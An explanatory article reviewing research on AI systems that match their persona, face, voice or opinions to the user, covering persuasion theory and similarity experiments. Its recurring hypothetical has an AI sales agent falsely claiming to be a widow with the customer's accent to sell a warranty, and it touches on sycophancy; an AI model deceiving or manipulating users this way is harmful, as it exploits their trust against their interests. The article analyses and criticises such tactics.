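# AI personas matched to the user's identity: effects on persuasion, the law and detection

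## What does it mean for an AI to match its persona to the user?

Persona tailoring means changing who an AI system appears to be to suit the person using it. The system may take on a face, a voice, a way of writing, a claimed identity or a set of opinions close to the user's own. Sellers and politicians have long done some of this, within the limits of what one person can pass for. A conversational AI can vary more because its character comes from written instructions and, where it speaks or shows a face, from synthetic sound and images. Some of the information needed for matching is already available. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) note in *Personalized to Persuade* that commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude store information about a user's background and adapt their answers to it.

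Matching an AI's persona to the user matters mainly because of an old idea that people are more easily persuaded by speakers who resemble them. Researchers call the degree of resemblance source similarity. It can be real or only perceived, and with an AI it is nearly always only perceived.

### Changing the speaker, the message or the audience

In a hypothetical case, a customer is buying a washing machine from an online shop that uses an AI sales agent. The agent infers from her name, her browser's language and a recent change to her account that she is a Spanish speaker in her sixties who has just been widowed. It presents itself as a woman of the same age with the same accent, says that it has also lost a husband, and recommends an extended warranty.

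Persona tailoring changes the apparent speaker to suit the user, which distinguishes it from microtargeting and message tailoring. Microtargeting uses data about a person to choose which message she sees. The shop would have been microtargeting if it had only used the customer's data to show her the warranty offer instead of a discount on a dryer. Message tailoring changes the arguments or wording but keeps the same apparent speaker. The shop would have been doing this if its usual assistant had pointed out that repairs are a nuisance to arrange alone. In practice the three overlap. The agent's claim to have a dead husband is both persona tailoring and message tailoring, because he is part of who the agent says it is and part of its case for the warranty.

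Researchers do not use the terms *targeting*, *tailoring* and *personalization* consistently. In health communication, targeting usually means addressing a subgroup and tailoring means addressing an individual, which is how *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* separates them. Personalization is used more loosely. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* reports that some researchers use it for telling people that information is relevant to them, while others reserve it for supplying relevant information. Yazan and colleagues study "contextualization", a kind of message tailoring in which an assistant explains things through the user's job or hobbies. The most useful division here is in *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* (2020), where Teeny,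 Siev and colleagues distinguish matching the content of an appeal, its source, or the setting in which it arrives. Persona tailoring matches the source to the user.

Experimenters can vary the source of a message separately from its content, at least roughly. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people discussed three stocks with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance. For half of them, the AI adjusted its reply length, punctuation, tone and hedging to the person's personality scores. Independently of that split, for half of them it tied every reply to a concrete fact about the person's life, such as their work or household. The evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same throughout. Adjusting the AI's style is close to persona tailoring, but it is a limited form of it because the AI never claimed to be anyone in particular.

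### Traits a system can match

| Trait | What the system changes | What the user can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Face | An avatar's age, sex, ethnicity or features | The face, though perhaps not a subtle likeness to her own |
| Voice | Pitch, pace, apparent age and sex | Audible at once |
| Accent and dialect | Pronunciation, regional words | Audible at once, and easy to take for chance |
| Writing style | Sentence length, slang, punctuation, emoji | Visible, but few people look for it |
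| Personality | Warmth, talkativeness, assertiveness | An impression that builds over several turns |
| Group membership | A stated or implied nationality, religion, party or trade | Plain when stated; she cannot check it |
| Life story | Claimed bereavement, children, illness, career | Plain; she cannot check it |
| Opinions | Agreement with what the user thinks | Plain, and hard to tell from sincere agreement |

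Matching the user's opinions overlaps with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. But a model can be sycophantic without adopting a persona.

The customer can hear the accent without knowing that someone chose it for her, because she can't tell from a single conversation what accent the next customer gets. Even when asked directly, people are poor at noticing adjustments of manner. Rahman and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether the AI's way of communicating felt similar to their own and tailored to them. People who received the tailored style averaged 5.23, while those who received a flat, standard style still averaged 4.72, above the midpoint. Tailored arguments were much easier to spot, with equivalent scores of 5.57 and 3.39.

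Matching can also be open. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) discusses therapeutic chatbots modelled on the user, which might share the user's sense of humour and choice of words, or speak as a younger version of the user. The user knows about the resemblance, which is the purpose of the product.

Language is a borderline trait, because answering a Spanish speaker in Spanish mainly helps her understand the agent. Matching her accent or age adds little to her understanding.

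### Why resemblance might persuade

The simplest reason a matched persona might persuade is that people tend to respond more warmly to those like themselves, which psychologists call similarity-attraction, and to go along with those they like. Familiarity may also add trust. Yazan and colleagues argue that a message framed in the listener's own context feels familiar, and that listeners take familiarity as a sign of a trustworthy source. Their argument concerns messages, but it applies at least as naturally to a familiar voice.

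A persona that resembles the customer can also lead her to assume that they share interests. A woman who has been through the same loss and lives on a similar income has probably faced the same choices, so her opinion of a washing machine warranty is useful. That inference is reasonable when the woman is real, but it fails with a tailored persona, because the AI agent has no household or washing machine and the shop chose the resemblance to fit the customer.

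Group loyalty, the last of the usual explanations, can have a strong effect. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues on conformity to an obviously wrong answer. People conformed 32% of the time when no group identity was involved, 58% when the pressure came from their own group, and 8% when it came from another group. Those groups were human, so the experiment doesn't show that people feel loyalty towards an AI that shares their accent.

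Resemblance might also not help, for equally ordinary reasons. Presenting a persona as a widow, for example, gives it no expertise on washing machines. A customer who knows that she is talking to a machine may find its claim to be bereaved absurd or offensive, and she may take an imitation of her accent as mockery. The system may also have inferred her identity wrongly. Teeny and colleagues describe cases in which matching backfires, although most of the literature has concluded that matching helps persuasion.

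### Two routes to a changed mind

The standard framework for sorting out these possibilities is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo described in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). They wanted to explain why nearly every variable that researchers had studied, even one as simple as the speaker's expertise, had increased persuasion in some experiments, made no difference in others and reduced it in the rest.

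They argued that the effect depends on how much the listener engages in *elaboration*, or careful thought about the information that bears on the issue. Elaboration ranges from none to a full examination of every argument, depending on whether the person cares about the issue (motivation) and can follow the arguments and has time to consider them (ability). People who elaborate more tend to change their minds through the merits of the arguments, which is called the central route. When they elaborate less, they tend to take the peripheral route and respond to a peripheral cue, a feature of the speaker or setting that sways people who are not weighing the arguments closely. The model also predicts that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, guide behaviour better and are more resistant to counter-arguments.

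Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied a message's argument quality, its source's expertise and its personal relevance to the listener. Argument quality mainly determined how persuasive the message was when the issue was personally relevant, and the source's expertise mainly did when it was not. Two years later, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed students a magazine advertisement endorsed by either sports celebrities or average citizens. The endorser mattered more to students with little involvement in the product, and the arguments mattered more to those with a lot.

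Neither experiment varied resemblance, so applying the model to matched personas is an extrapolation, though a natural one. It suggests that the sales agent's persona should influence the customer most when she is tired, the sum is small and the terms are long. The persona should also influence her when she cares a great deal but cannot judge how often washing machines break down, because people who are motivated but unable to judge a claim still rely on cues. The effect may fade, but that gives her little protection because it only has to last until she pays.

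Within the model, resemblance can also serve as an argument. If a woman in the same position really had found the warranty worth buying, a careful customer would be right to take that into account. Resemblance can also make the customer pay closer attention, which helps the seller if the case for the warranty is good and hurts if it is bad.

This flexibility is also a weakness, because a model in which the same trait can help, hurt or do nothing will fit almost any result after the fact, unless the experimenter has controlled or measured how hard people were thinking. Some psychologists also doubt that there are two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed a single route, in which people weigh both cues and arguments as evidence, with more or less effort. On either view, resemblance should matter less when the listener has better evidence and is motivated to use it.

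### Measuring a similarity effect

Suppose researchers ask young and old users to rate their view on a question from 0 to 100, have each user talk to an AI with either a young or an old persona, and then ask for the rating again. Attitude change is the shift from the first rating to the second. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Young persona | Old persona | Neutral persona |
|---|---|---|---|
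| Young users | 6 points | 4 points | 5 points |
| Old users | 3 points | 5 points | 5 points |

Users' answers move 5.5 points on average when the persona matches their age group (young with young, old with old) and 3.5 points when it doesn't. The similarity effect, measured against a mismatched persona, is therefore 2 points, or 0.08 standard deviations if answers to the question have a standard deviation of 25 points.

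Calculating this number requires testing both kinds of user with both kinds of persona. Comparing young users who met the young persona (6) with old users who met it (3) would give 3 points, but part of that gap exists because the young users in this example are easier to persuade in general. If only young users were tested, the young persona might do better simply because it is more persuasive to everyone. Researchers should also assign personas at random. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), for instance, participants met an assistant with a randomly chosen personality and opinion, so some were matched and others were not.

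The neutral column shows the effect of a persona that signals neither youth nor age, which moves everyone 5 points. Compared with that baseline, matching adds only 0.5 points. The other 1.5 points of the "similarity effect" arise because a mismatched persona moves users less than the neutral one does. Old users move no further with a persona of their own age than with the neutral one, but they move 2 points less with a young one.

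In real data, most of a matching effect can come from resistance to the mismatched message. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, showed 1,101 American adults one of three advertisements for a fictional charity working on crime and policing, with liberal, conservative or politically neutral themes. Among moderate liberals, their statistical model estimated that the liberal advertisement gained 0.07 standard deviations over the neutral one, while the conservative advertisement lost 1.05. A study without the neutral advertisement would have reported a matching effect of 1.12, nearly all of it resistance to the wrong message. The liberal advertisement did significantly better than both alternatives only among strong liberals, and the conservative one only among strong conservatives. The study matched messages rather than speakers, but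 the same arithmetic applies to a persona. The conformity figures from 1990 divide more evenly, with 26 percentage points gained from one's own group and 24 lost to the other.

The right baseline depends on the question. A shop deciding whether to build matched personas would otherwise use its ordinary assistant, so it should look at the gain over a neutral persona. But if that ordinary assistant comes across as a cheerful young man, it is a mismatch for the widow, and the larger figure, the gain over a mismatched persona, is the relevant one for her. A truly neutral persona can also be hard to build, especially in speech, because every voice suggests some age and sex.

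Many studies ask people how convincing the speaker was instead of measuring attitude change. This measure, called perceived persuasiveness, can rank the less persuasive persona higher. Suppose three people rate persona A's persuasiveness at 60, 70 and 80 out of 100, and their views move 2, 4 and 6 points respectively. Three others rate persona B at 50, 60 and 70, and their views move 4, 6 and 8 points. Across all six people, higher ratings go with bigger shifts (correlation 0.45). Yet persona A has a higher average rating than persona B (70 against 60) and a smaller average shift (4 points against 6).

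Dillard, Weber and Vail's *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007) found a mean correlation of 0.41 between the two across 40 cases. They took this as support for using ratings to test messages in advance, but it does not settle which of two personas works better. Recent AI experiments have found gaps in both directions between people's ratings and the effects on them. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated an AI-written iPhone advertisement as more effective when it matched their personality (a coefficient of 0.25), but their willingness to pay hardly changed (0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.27, which does not rule out a modest effect). Rahman and colleagues found the opposite with tailored arguments, which changed people's decisions without detectably changing how much they trusted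 or liked the AI.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Petty and Cacioppo define persuasion as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication. That definition suits a laboratory, but it covers both honest arguments and confidence tricks, so judging the sales agent requires a narrower one. In the narrower sense, persuasion changes a person's mind through considerations that she can weigh for herself and that would be just as convincing if she knew how and why the speaker had chosen them. Manipulation changes her mind by getting around her judgement, typically by hiding or faking something she would want to take into account.

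Using a peripheral cue, such as a speaker's expertise, is not always manipulative, because relying on a real expert is often reasonable. The agent's story about a dead husband is manipulative because it would stop persuading the customer once she learned that the shop had made it up for her. It is harder to say whether having the agent speak in her accent is manipulative.

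## Are people more easily persuaded by other people who resemble them?

Experiments with human speakers have had mixed results. Resemblance helped salesmen and doctors persuade people in some experiments, but it made almost no difference in the largest set of experiments on political conversation.

### Shoppers, students and liking

In the classic experiment, Timothy Brock's *Communicator-Recipient Similarity and Decision Change* (1965), two salesmen in a shop's paint department tried to persuade customers to buy paint at a different price from the one they had chosen. The salesman told some customers that he had recently used about as much paint as they were buying, and told others that he had used twenty times as much. Customers switched more often when he said he had used a similar amount, even though someone who had used more ought to know more about paint. This held whether he recommended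 a more expensive paint or a cheaper one.

Brock's salesman had something in common with the customer that was relevant to the purchase, whereas Burger, Messian and colleagues tested irrelevant similarities in *What a Coincidence!* (2004). When students believed that they shared a birthday with a stranger, 62% agreed to read the stranger's eight-page essay and write comments on it, compared with 34% without the coincidence. In another experiment, students heard that they and the stranger had the same type of fingerprint. When the experimenter called the type rare, 82% agreed to a similar request, compared with 55% when it was common and 48% when there was no match. Each percentage comes from only a few dozen students, and the experiments measured whether they agreed to a favour, not whether they changed their minds.

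The usual explanation for such results is that people like those who resemble them. Montoya, Horton and Kirchner, in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?* (2008), pooled 313 studies and found that liking had a correlation of 0.47 with actual similarity and 0.39 with perceived similarity. The link with actual similarity was strongest when people had only read about each other, weaker once they had met, and absent in existing relationships, where perceived similarity was still linked to liking. This might help designers of matched personas, who only need the user to perceive a resemblance. But people may also assume that they have a lot in common with someone because they already like them, and liking a speaker doesn't necessarily mean being persuaded by them.

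Resemblance probably affects persuasion less than some other traits of a speaker do. Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, found that differences between speakers explained 9% of the variance in persuasion on average, a correlation of about 0.3. Expertise had the largest effect, at 16%. Both figures are likely to be too high, because the averages cover only studies that reported significant findings.

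### Eight experiments on political conversation

A long conversation about a contested issue is not much like an encounter in a shop or a psychology laboratory. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) pooled eight American experiments on such conversations, with 6,139 observations in total. In six, trained canvassers went door to door and talked with voters about transgender rights, undocumented immigrants or abortion. In the other two, Democrats and Republicans without training talked to each other by video call, and the researchers measured hostility towards the other party.

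The canvassing researchers assigned canvassers to voters at random, and the video researchers paired people in the order they happened to arrive. Leaving the pairing to chance matters because canvassers who choose their own streets may choose people like themselves, who could be easier or harder to persuade for other reasons. For each experiment, Broockman and colleagues estimated how far the conversation moved people compared with a control group, once for pairs who shared a trait and once for pairs who did not. The difference between the two estimates measures the effect of similarity relative to a mismatched speaker, not a neutral one.

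Canvassing conversations moved people by about 0.10 standard deviations, and shared race added 0.007 to that effect, with a standard error of 0.028. In a small survey of campaigners and academics who specialise in persuasion or prejudice, 80% had expected a canvasser of the voter's own race to do better. Sharing a gender or being within fifteen years of each other in age made no detectable difference either. The video calls had a larger average effect, about 0.33 standard deviations, which also did not detectably depend on whether the two people matched.

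The upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for shared race is 0.06 standard deviations. Broockman and colleagues calculated that a campaign would need a gain of about 0.10 to justify the trouble of matching canvassers to voters, so a campaign can safely skip the matching. But a gain of 0.06 would still be more than half the average effect of the conversation. An AI company can change a persona at almost no cost, so it might want a gain far too small to interest a campaign.

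The experiments also provide little evidence about people who match on several traits at once. Only 5% of conversations paired people of the same race, gender and age, and Broockman and colleagues could not rule out large effects for that group. This is a serious gap because a tailored persona could match the user on all three traits every time. The estimate for voters of colour is also imprecise. Shared race had an estimated effect of −0.013 standard deviations among them, with a standard error of 0.087, so the true effect could be a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm.

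### Doctors, condoms and vaccines

Health research offers better evidence that resemblance helps. For *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (2019), Alsan, Garrick and Graziani set up a clinic in Oakland, California, and randomly assigned 637 Black men to 14 male doctors, six of whom were Black. Each man saw a photograph of his doctor and chose which of four screening tests and a flu shot he wanted. He could change his choices after meeting the doctor.

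The photograph had no detectable effect on what the men chose. After the consultation, men with a Black doctor accepted about 71% of the four tests, compared with 53% for men with a non-Black doctor. The gap was widest for the cholesterol test, which requires a blood sample. Among men with a non-Black doctor, 36% agreed to it, and having a Black doctor raised that by 26 percentage points. Yet the men rated both groups of doctors at about 4.8 out of 5.

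With so few doctors, one or two unusually persuasive ones could have distorted the result, but it held up when Alsan and colleagues dropped the most successful Black doctor and the least successful non-Black one. It is harder to rule out that the Black doctors were more persuasive with everyone, because nearly all the patients were Black. The twelve patients of other backgrounds were 20 percentage points less likely to choose the more invasive services when they saw a Black doctor, which suggests resemblance was involved, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

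Research on HIV prevention covers more people and more kinds of match, but its comparisons are weaker. *Conceptualizing the Influence of Social Agents of Behavior Change* (Durantini, Albarracín and colleagues, 2006) analysed 166 groups of participants in programmes promoting condom use. It compared programmes whose messengers resembled at least some of the recipients with programmes whose messengers resembled none. The table gives the average rise in condom use, in standard deviations.

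| Most recipients were | Shared trait | Similar messenger | Dissimilar messenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Gender | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Men | Gender | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Women | Ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Men | Ethnicity | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Black | Ethnicity | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| White | Ethnicity | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Under 21 | Age | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Over 21 | Age | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Similar messengers did much better with women, Black recipients and young people. Men changed more when the messenger came from a different ethnic group. Durantini and colleagues argue that people with less social power depend more on others for knowledge and support, and so pay more attention to who is speaking. They also found that similar messengers worked by changing what recipients believed other people expected of them, not their knowledge or attitudes.

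These differences are probably less reliable than they look, because the comparison is between programmes. A programme that sends women to talk to women may differ from others in many ways, and the researchers could not adjust for all of them. When they used a statistical model that allows the true effect to vary between programmes, the pattern stayed the same but many of the findings became much less significant. They also cite a multi-site trial with 32 counsellors, in which matching counsellors to clients had no significant association with new infections. In the researchers' own data, expertise had a more consistent effect than resemblance and helped with both men and women.

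Video experiments allow a better-controlled test, because every speaker can read the same script. In *Effect of Physician-Delivered COVID-19 Public Health Messages and Messages Acknowledging Racial Inequity*, Torres, Ogbu-Nwobodo and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned Black and white adults to watch videos by Black or white doctors. Among the 18,223 people who completed the survey, the COVID-19 videos improved knowledge and led people to look for more information. Tailoring the videos to Black viewers, which included using Black doctors, made no difference to knowledge or individual behaviour. An earlier trial by the same team found that Black viewers looked for slightly more information after seeing a Black doctor.

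An experiment with actors may be the closest human equivalent to persona tailoring. In *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand*, Alsan and Eichmeyer (2024) showed 2,893 Black and white men without a college education a short video about the flu vaccine. Black men who saw a Black actor playing a doctor rated the message about 0.14 standard deviations higher than those who saw a white one, but they were not significantly more likely to get vaccinated. White men's ratings did not depend on the doctor's race.

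The same Black actors also recorded the script in a plain white shirt, as ordinary members of the public. Black men thought these speakers much less qualified than the doctors, yet those who watched them were 15 percentage points more likely to report later that they or someone in their household had got a flu shot. Many participants had dropped out by then, so that figure may be unreliable. The change of clothes also made the speaker more like the viewer in social class while taking away his medical authority. Still, the same actor reading the same script had different effects depending on who he appeared to be.

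Other video studies suggest that resemblance can increase trust and attention. In *The Effect of Racial Concordance on Patient Trust in Online Videos* (2023), Black adults trusted information about prostate cancer more when a Black speaker presented it. *Evaluation of online videos to engage viewers and support decision-making* (2023) reports that viewers of COVID-19 vaccine videos had 1.89 times the odds of watching to the end when they shared the presenter's race. Neither result shows that viewers followed the speaker's recommendations.

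### Why the results differ

Broockman and colleagues attribute their result to the thinking that a conversation prompts. According to the elaboration likelihood model, people who are thinking hard give little weight to peripheral cues, such as who is speaking. Burger's results with students fit this explanation well, since few people deliberate over a small favour.

The results from the Oakland men do not fit the idea that resemblance persuades mainly when people put little effort into thinking. A photograph of a doctor is close to a pure cue, but it had no effect, and the gap appeared during the conversation, when careful thought should have kept it small. The men were paying attention to the tablet, because an offer of $5 on the same device raised demand for the flu shot by 19 points. The video trials do not fit well either, because watching a video takes less effort than holding a conversation,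 yet matching the doctor's race in videos has had little effect on behaviour. If effort is nonetheless the main factor, a matched AI persona should matter more in a quick exchange at a checkout than in a long discussion.

Perhaps resemblance helps only when the shared trait is relevant to the subject. A customer can learn something from a man who has just painted a room the size of hers. A Black patient may expect a Black doctor to understand him better. In a separate survey by Alsan and colleagues, nearly 65% of Black men chose a doctor of their own race as the one who would best understand their concerns, though only about half did so when asked who was best qualified. The canvasser's race, age or gender often had little to do with the issue being discussed, and Broockman and colleagues suggest varying how relevant the shared trait is in future experiments. In Oakland, being close to the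 doctor in age or education made no detectable difference, although the researchers had not randomised those matches.

People are more willing to do a favour for someone who shares their birthday, even though the similarity has nothing to do with the request. Relevance may still matter when the aim is to change someone's beliefs. If so, an AI discussing a user's illness would persuade her more by claiming to have the same illness than by speaking in her accent, at least until she remembered that software can't get ill.

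Mistrust of the usual messenger could explain why the health benefits of resemblance are concentrated in certain groups. Black Americans have historical reasons to distrust doctors, including the US Public Health Service's syphilis experiment in Tuskegee, Alabama. In Oakland, the advantage of a Black doctor grew by about 5 percentage points with each step on a three-point scale of medical mistrust, but the standard error was 3 points, so this could be chance. Comparing the most and least mistrustful men gave a clearer difference of 14 points, but the most mistrustful group had only 50 men.

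The vaccine videos give mixed support to the mistrust explanation. Speakers in ordinary clothes worked best on men who had never had a flu shot, as it predicts. But doctors of the viewer's own race significantly raised the intention to get vaccinated only among men who had been vaccinated within the previous two years. If mistrust is what matters, an AI persona should help most with users who distrust the company or profession it represents. It should help less with users who distrust AI, because they would still be talking to an AI.

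The studies also differ in that canvassing researchers asked about attitudes, while many of the health researchers looked at behaviour. This difference alone doesn't explain the results. If resemblance acted as a peripheral cue, it should change attitudes more easily than behaviour, but in Oakland it changed the men's behaviour and not their ratings of their doctors. The vaccine videos produced the opposite pattern when the doctor was the same race as the viewer.

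It may matter more whether the speaker is still present when the person decides. Brock's customers, Burger's students and the Oakland patients all made their choice in front of the person asking. Canvassed voters answered a survey afterwards, and the men who watched the vaccine videos had to get the shot later. The HIV programmes are an exception, since half of them measured condom use three months or more after the programme, though their evidence for matching is weaker. If presence matters, a matched AI persona would have more effect on what a user buys during the chat than on what she thinks a week later.

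People who resemble each other may also communicate better, and Alsan and colleagues think this explains the Oakland result. Men with a Black doctor were 10 percentage points more likely to raise other health matters with him, but the standard error was 15 points, so the direct evidence is weak. The vaccine videos are consistent with this explanation, because sharing the viewer's race did not significantly change vaccination when actors had to read a fixed script.

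An experimenter can separate these possibilities more cleanly with an AI than with a doctor, by giving several personas exactly the same words. If resemblance itself persuades people, the matched persona should do better. If the benefit comes from better communication, a new face or voice would add little, and the seller would have to change what the agent says.

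## What happens when a face or voice is altered to resemble the user?

Software can change a speaker's face or voice for each listener without changing the words. Researchers did this long before generative AI, using photographs of politicians, animated heads and synthetic speech. Some early studies found large effects, but several later experiments found smaller ones or none. Most of the studies asked people for ratings and did not observe their later behavior.

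### Blending a voter's face with a candidate's

Face morphing blends two faces into one picture. Someone marks the same points on both photographs, such as the corners of the eyes and the line of the jaw, and the software moves each point to a weighted average of its two positions. It then stretches both photographs to fit the new points and mixes their colours in the same proportions. A blend of 60% politician and 40% voter still passes for the politician.

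*Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence* (Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2008) reports three experiments in which candidates' faces were blended with those of American voters. The first used Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, who were running for governor of Florida in 2006 and were little known elsewhere. Each of 73 voters saw one candidate blended 60:40 with the voter's own face and the other blended with a stranger's. Voters rated their warmth towards the candidates on a 100-point scale, giving an average of 56.1 to the one blended with their own face and 45.8 to the other. No participant in any of the three experiments noticed their own face.

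Both pictures were blends, so any flaw or improvement from morphing should have affected them equally. The 10.3-point similarity effect is therefore a gain over a face with no special resemblance to the voter. Such a face is closer to a neutral baseline than to a mismatched one.

The researchers also calculated each voter's preference between the two men on a standardised scale. According to a commentary on the political science site Good Authority, voters whose faces were blended with Crist's favoured him by 0.60, and those whose faces were blended with Davis's favoured Davis by 0.37. Bailenson and colleagues called this 0.97 difference extremely large, while the commentary called it moderate. The difference counts the effect twice, since resemblance helped Crist in one group and Davis in the other, so the effect per candidate is about half a standard deviation. That is still far more than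 the 0.10 shift produced by canvassing conversations, although an opinion of an unfamiliar politician is presumably easier to change than a view on abortion.

With only 73 voters, the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 10 points. If the gap between the two candidates' scores had a standard deviation of 30 points across voters (an invented but plausible figure), the 95% interval would run from about 3 to 17 points. The laboratory's summary lists over 1,000 voters across the experiments, but some dropped out before completing them. People who left before they saw a blend can't have left because of it, so their absence should not bias the comparison between faces. However, the results describe only people who were willing to give researchers a photograph and then finish the survey.

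The second experiment, run a week before the 2004 presidential election, blended participants' faces with those of George W. Bush or John Kerry. Resemblance did not affect strong partisans' preferences, but weak partisans and independents, analysed as one group, preferred the candidate whose face had been blended with their own. Good Authority points out that weak partisans often vote much like strong ones, so the effect might be limited to true independents, about 10% of the population.

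In the third experiment, voters judged possible candidates for the 2008 presidential election, some famous (Hillary Clinton, Rudy Giuliani) and some not (Evan Bayh, Robert Ehrlich). A candidate's party and policies mattered more than resemblance, which helped only the unfamiliar candidates. When Bailenson and colleagues pooled all three experiments, they found no effect on ratings of Bush, Kerry, Clinton, Giuliani, John Edwards or Elizabeth Dole. This result does not fit well with their conclusion that voters rely partly on facial similarity "even in high-profile elections".

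The pattern fits the elaboration likelihood model, in which cues matter less to people who have better information. It also suggests that a matched face would help a new sales agent more than a familiar brand character. But the voters were judging the candidate himself, and nobody tried to persuade them of anything else. A shopper might like a sales agent whose face resembles hers and still decline the warranty it offers.

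It is also unclear whether resemblance was the cause, because a voter's own face is one of the faces she knows best. People tend to like what they have seen often, so she may prefer a candidate whose face is blended with hers because it seems familiar. Researchers could test this by blending the candidate's face with that of her sister-in-law or a close colleague, who would be familiar without looking like her.

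### AI-generated faces and avatars

In 2008 Bailenson estimated that blending two faces took 15 minutes and cost $20, and imagined a campaign filling a room with people to morph the face of every voter in a swing state. Good Authority replied that both parties could do this and the effects would probably cancel out. That is less reassuring for a customer in an online shop, where only one seller is in the conversation.

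Generative AI has since removed most of the work of making a face resemble the viewer, but few studies have tested the effect of such faces directly. The clearest recent evidence comes from two advertising studies summarised by the Advertising Research Foundation (2026). Viewers responded better to an AI-generated face that looked somewhat like their own, but became less willing to buy when the likeness was too strong. Purchase intentions were highest between roughly 50% and 70% similarity, with a peak at about 57%. Arno De Caigny, who presented the work at an Advertising Research Foundation event, called the decline a "too-similar-to-me effect".

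These percentages come from an AI-based measure of how alike two faces are, so they can't be compared with the 40% share of the voter's face in the blended candidate faces. With another measure, the peak would probably be at a different percentage. The result is also about what people said they would buy, which can differ from what they actually buy.

Suggested reasons for the decline are that a close likeness makes people uncomfortable, seems intrusive or alerts them to the persuasion attempt. This fits Bailenson's remark that people in follow-up tests reacted badly when they knew their picture had been merged with a candidate's. If awareness spoils the effect, the most persuasive face is one that resembles the user without her noticing, and a seller gains nothing by making the copy more exact.

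Some systems show people an obvious copy of themselves for a different purpose. The exercise tool in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) puts the user's face on the body of a fitter person performing the exercise well, to show her what she could do. Any benefit might come from that encouragement, so such tools provide little evidence about whether she would trust a separate speaker who looked like her.

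Designers can match an avatar's race or sex to the user's more easily than its features, but they must then account for the fact that some avatars may do better with everyone, whether or not they match. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), participants met an AI job interviewer that appeared as a Black or white man or woman. Participants' ethnicity and gender were balanced across the avatars. On average, they rated the Black interviewers 5.64 for cognitive trust (roughly, confidence in their competence) and the white ones 5.28. They were also more willing to have such an interview again when the avatar was Black.

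Users may also not recognize their own features in an avatar. *Individual's Social Perception of Virtual Avatars Embodied with Their Habitual Facial Expressions* (2021) reports that people did not see themselves in avatars with their facial appearance, but did see a similarity in avatars with their facial movements.

### Copying the listener's movements

People often copy each other's posture and gestures without noticing, which is known as the chameleon effect. Psychologists have found that people tend to like someone who copies them. A virtual agent can copy a listener by recording their movements and repeating them after a short delay.

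In *Digital Chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2005) had an agent argue for a campus security policy to students wearing virtual reality helmets. For half the students, the agent repeated their own head movements four seconds later. For the others, it repeated the previous participant's movements, which were equally natural but unrelated to theirs. *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too* (Jarrett, 2005) reports that 69 students took part and that the speech lasted 195 seconds. The students knew the agent was a computer program, but they found it more persuasive and likeable when it copied them.

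Eight students realised that the agent was copying them, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. All eight must have come from the half that the agent copied. If observant people are also harder to persuade, removing them from only that half would make copying look more effective than it was. A company using such an agent couldn't exclude the customers who noticed, so the effect might be weaker in practice.

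A preregistered experiment in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016) has since cast doubt on the effect. Hale and Hamilton first ran an exploratory study in which 50 people took turns describing photographs with two avatars, one of which copied their head and upper-body movements. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated their rapport with the copying avatar at 0.69 and with the other at 0.63. Copying did not detectably change trust, perceived similarity or how smooth the conversation felt, and the difference in rapport would not have been statistically significant after correcting for the number of things measured.

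Hale and Hamilton then fixed their methods and analysis in advance and recruited 40 more people, some European and some East Asian. Each person met four avatars. Two appeared European and had British accents, and two appeared East Asian and had Chinese accents. One avatar in each pair copied the person's movements. Neither copying nor a shared regional background had a significant effect on liking, rapport or trust.

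The participants also walked through a virtual maze in which they could ask the avatars for directions. They followed the advice about 63% of the time, whether the avatar was from their own region or the other one. Few other tests have matched an artificial speaker to the user in both looks and accent and recorded what the user did. Forty people are too few to rule out a small benefit from matching, and two avatars per region provide only weak evidence about ethnicity in general.

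The study differed from Bailenson and Yee's in that its avatars described photographs instead of arguing for a policy, and waited three seconds before copying instead of four. Participants also trusted the copying avatars slightly more, though the difference fell just short of significance. But other attempts have been inconsistent too. Hale and Hamilton describe one in which copying increased liking and trust with one avatar but had no significant effect with another. They also describe a follow-up that added similar goals and a similar appearance, where the result depended on how the researchers measured trust.

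Experiments since then have not settled the matter, and overall the evidence that copied movement persuades people is weak. In *Using mimicry of body movements by a virtual agent* (2018), people with and without schizophrenia gave higher ratings on one of three questions about comfort when the agent copied them, but were no more eager to meet it again. *The Reverse Chameleon Effect* (2020) reports negative social consequences when an agent moves its left side as people move their left, instead of mirroring them.

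### Matching voices and accents

Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee published the classic experiments on synthetic voices in 2001, in *Does Computer-Synthesized Speech Manifest Personality?* They made a plainly artificial voice sound extroverted by increasing its speed, volume, pitch and pitch variation, and introverted by doing the reverse. Extroverted and introverted participants then heard one of the voices read book reviews on a shopping site. They rated the voice, the review and the reviewer more favourably when the voice matched their own personality. A second experiment, with descriptions of auction items, had the same result, and participants also preferred voices whose personality suited the text.

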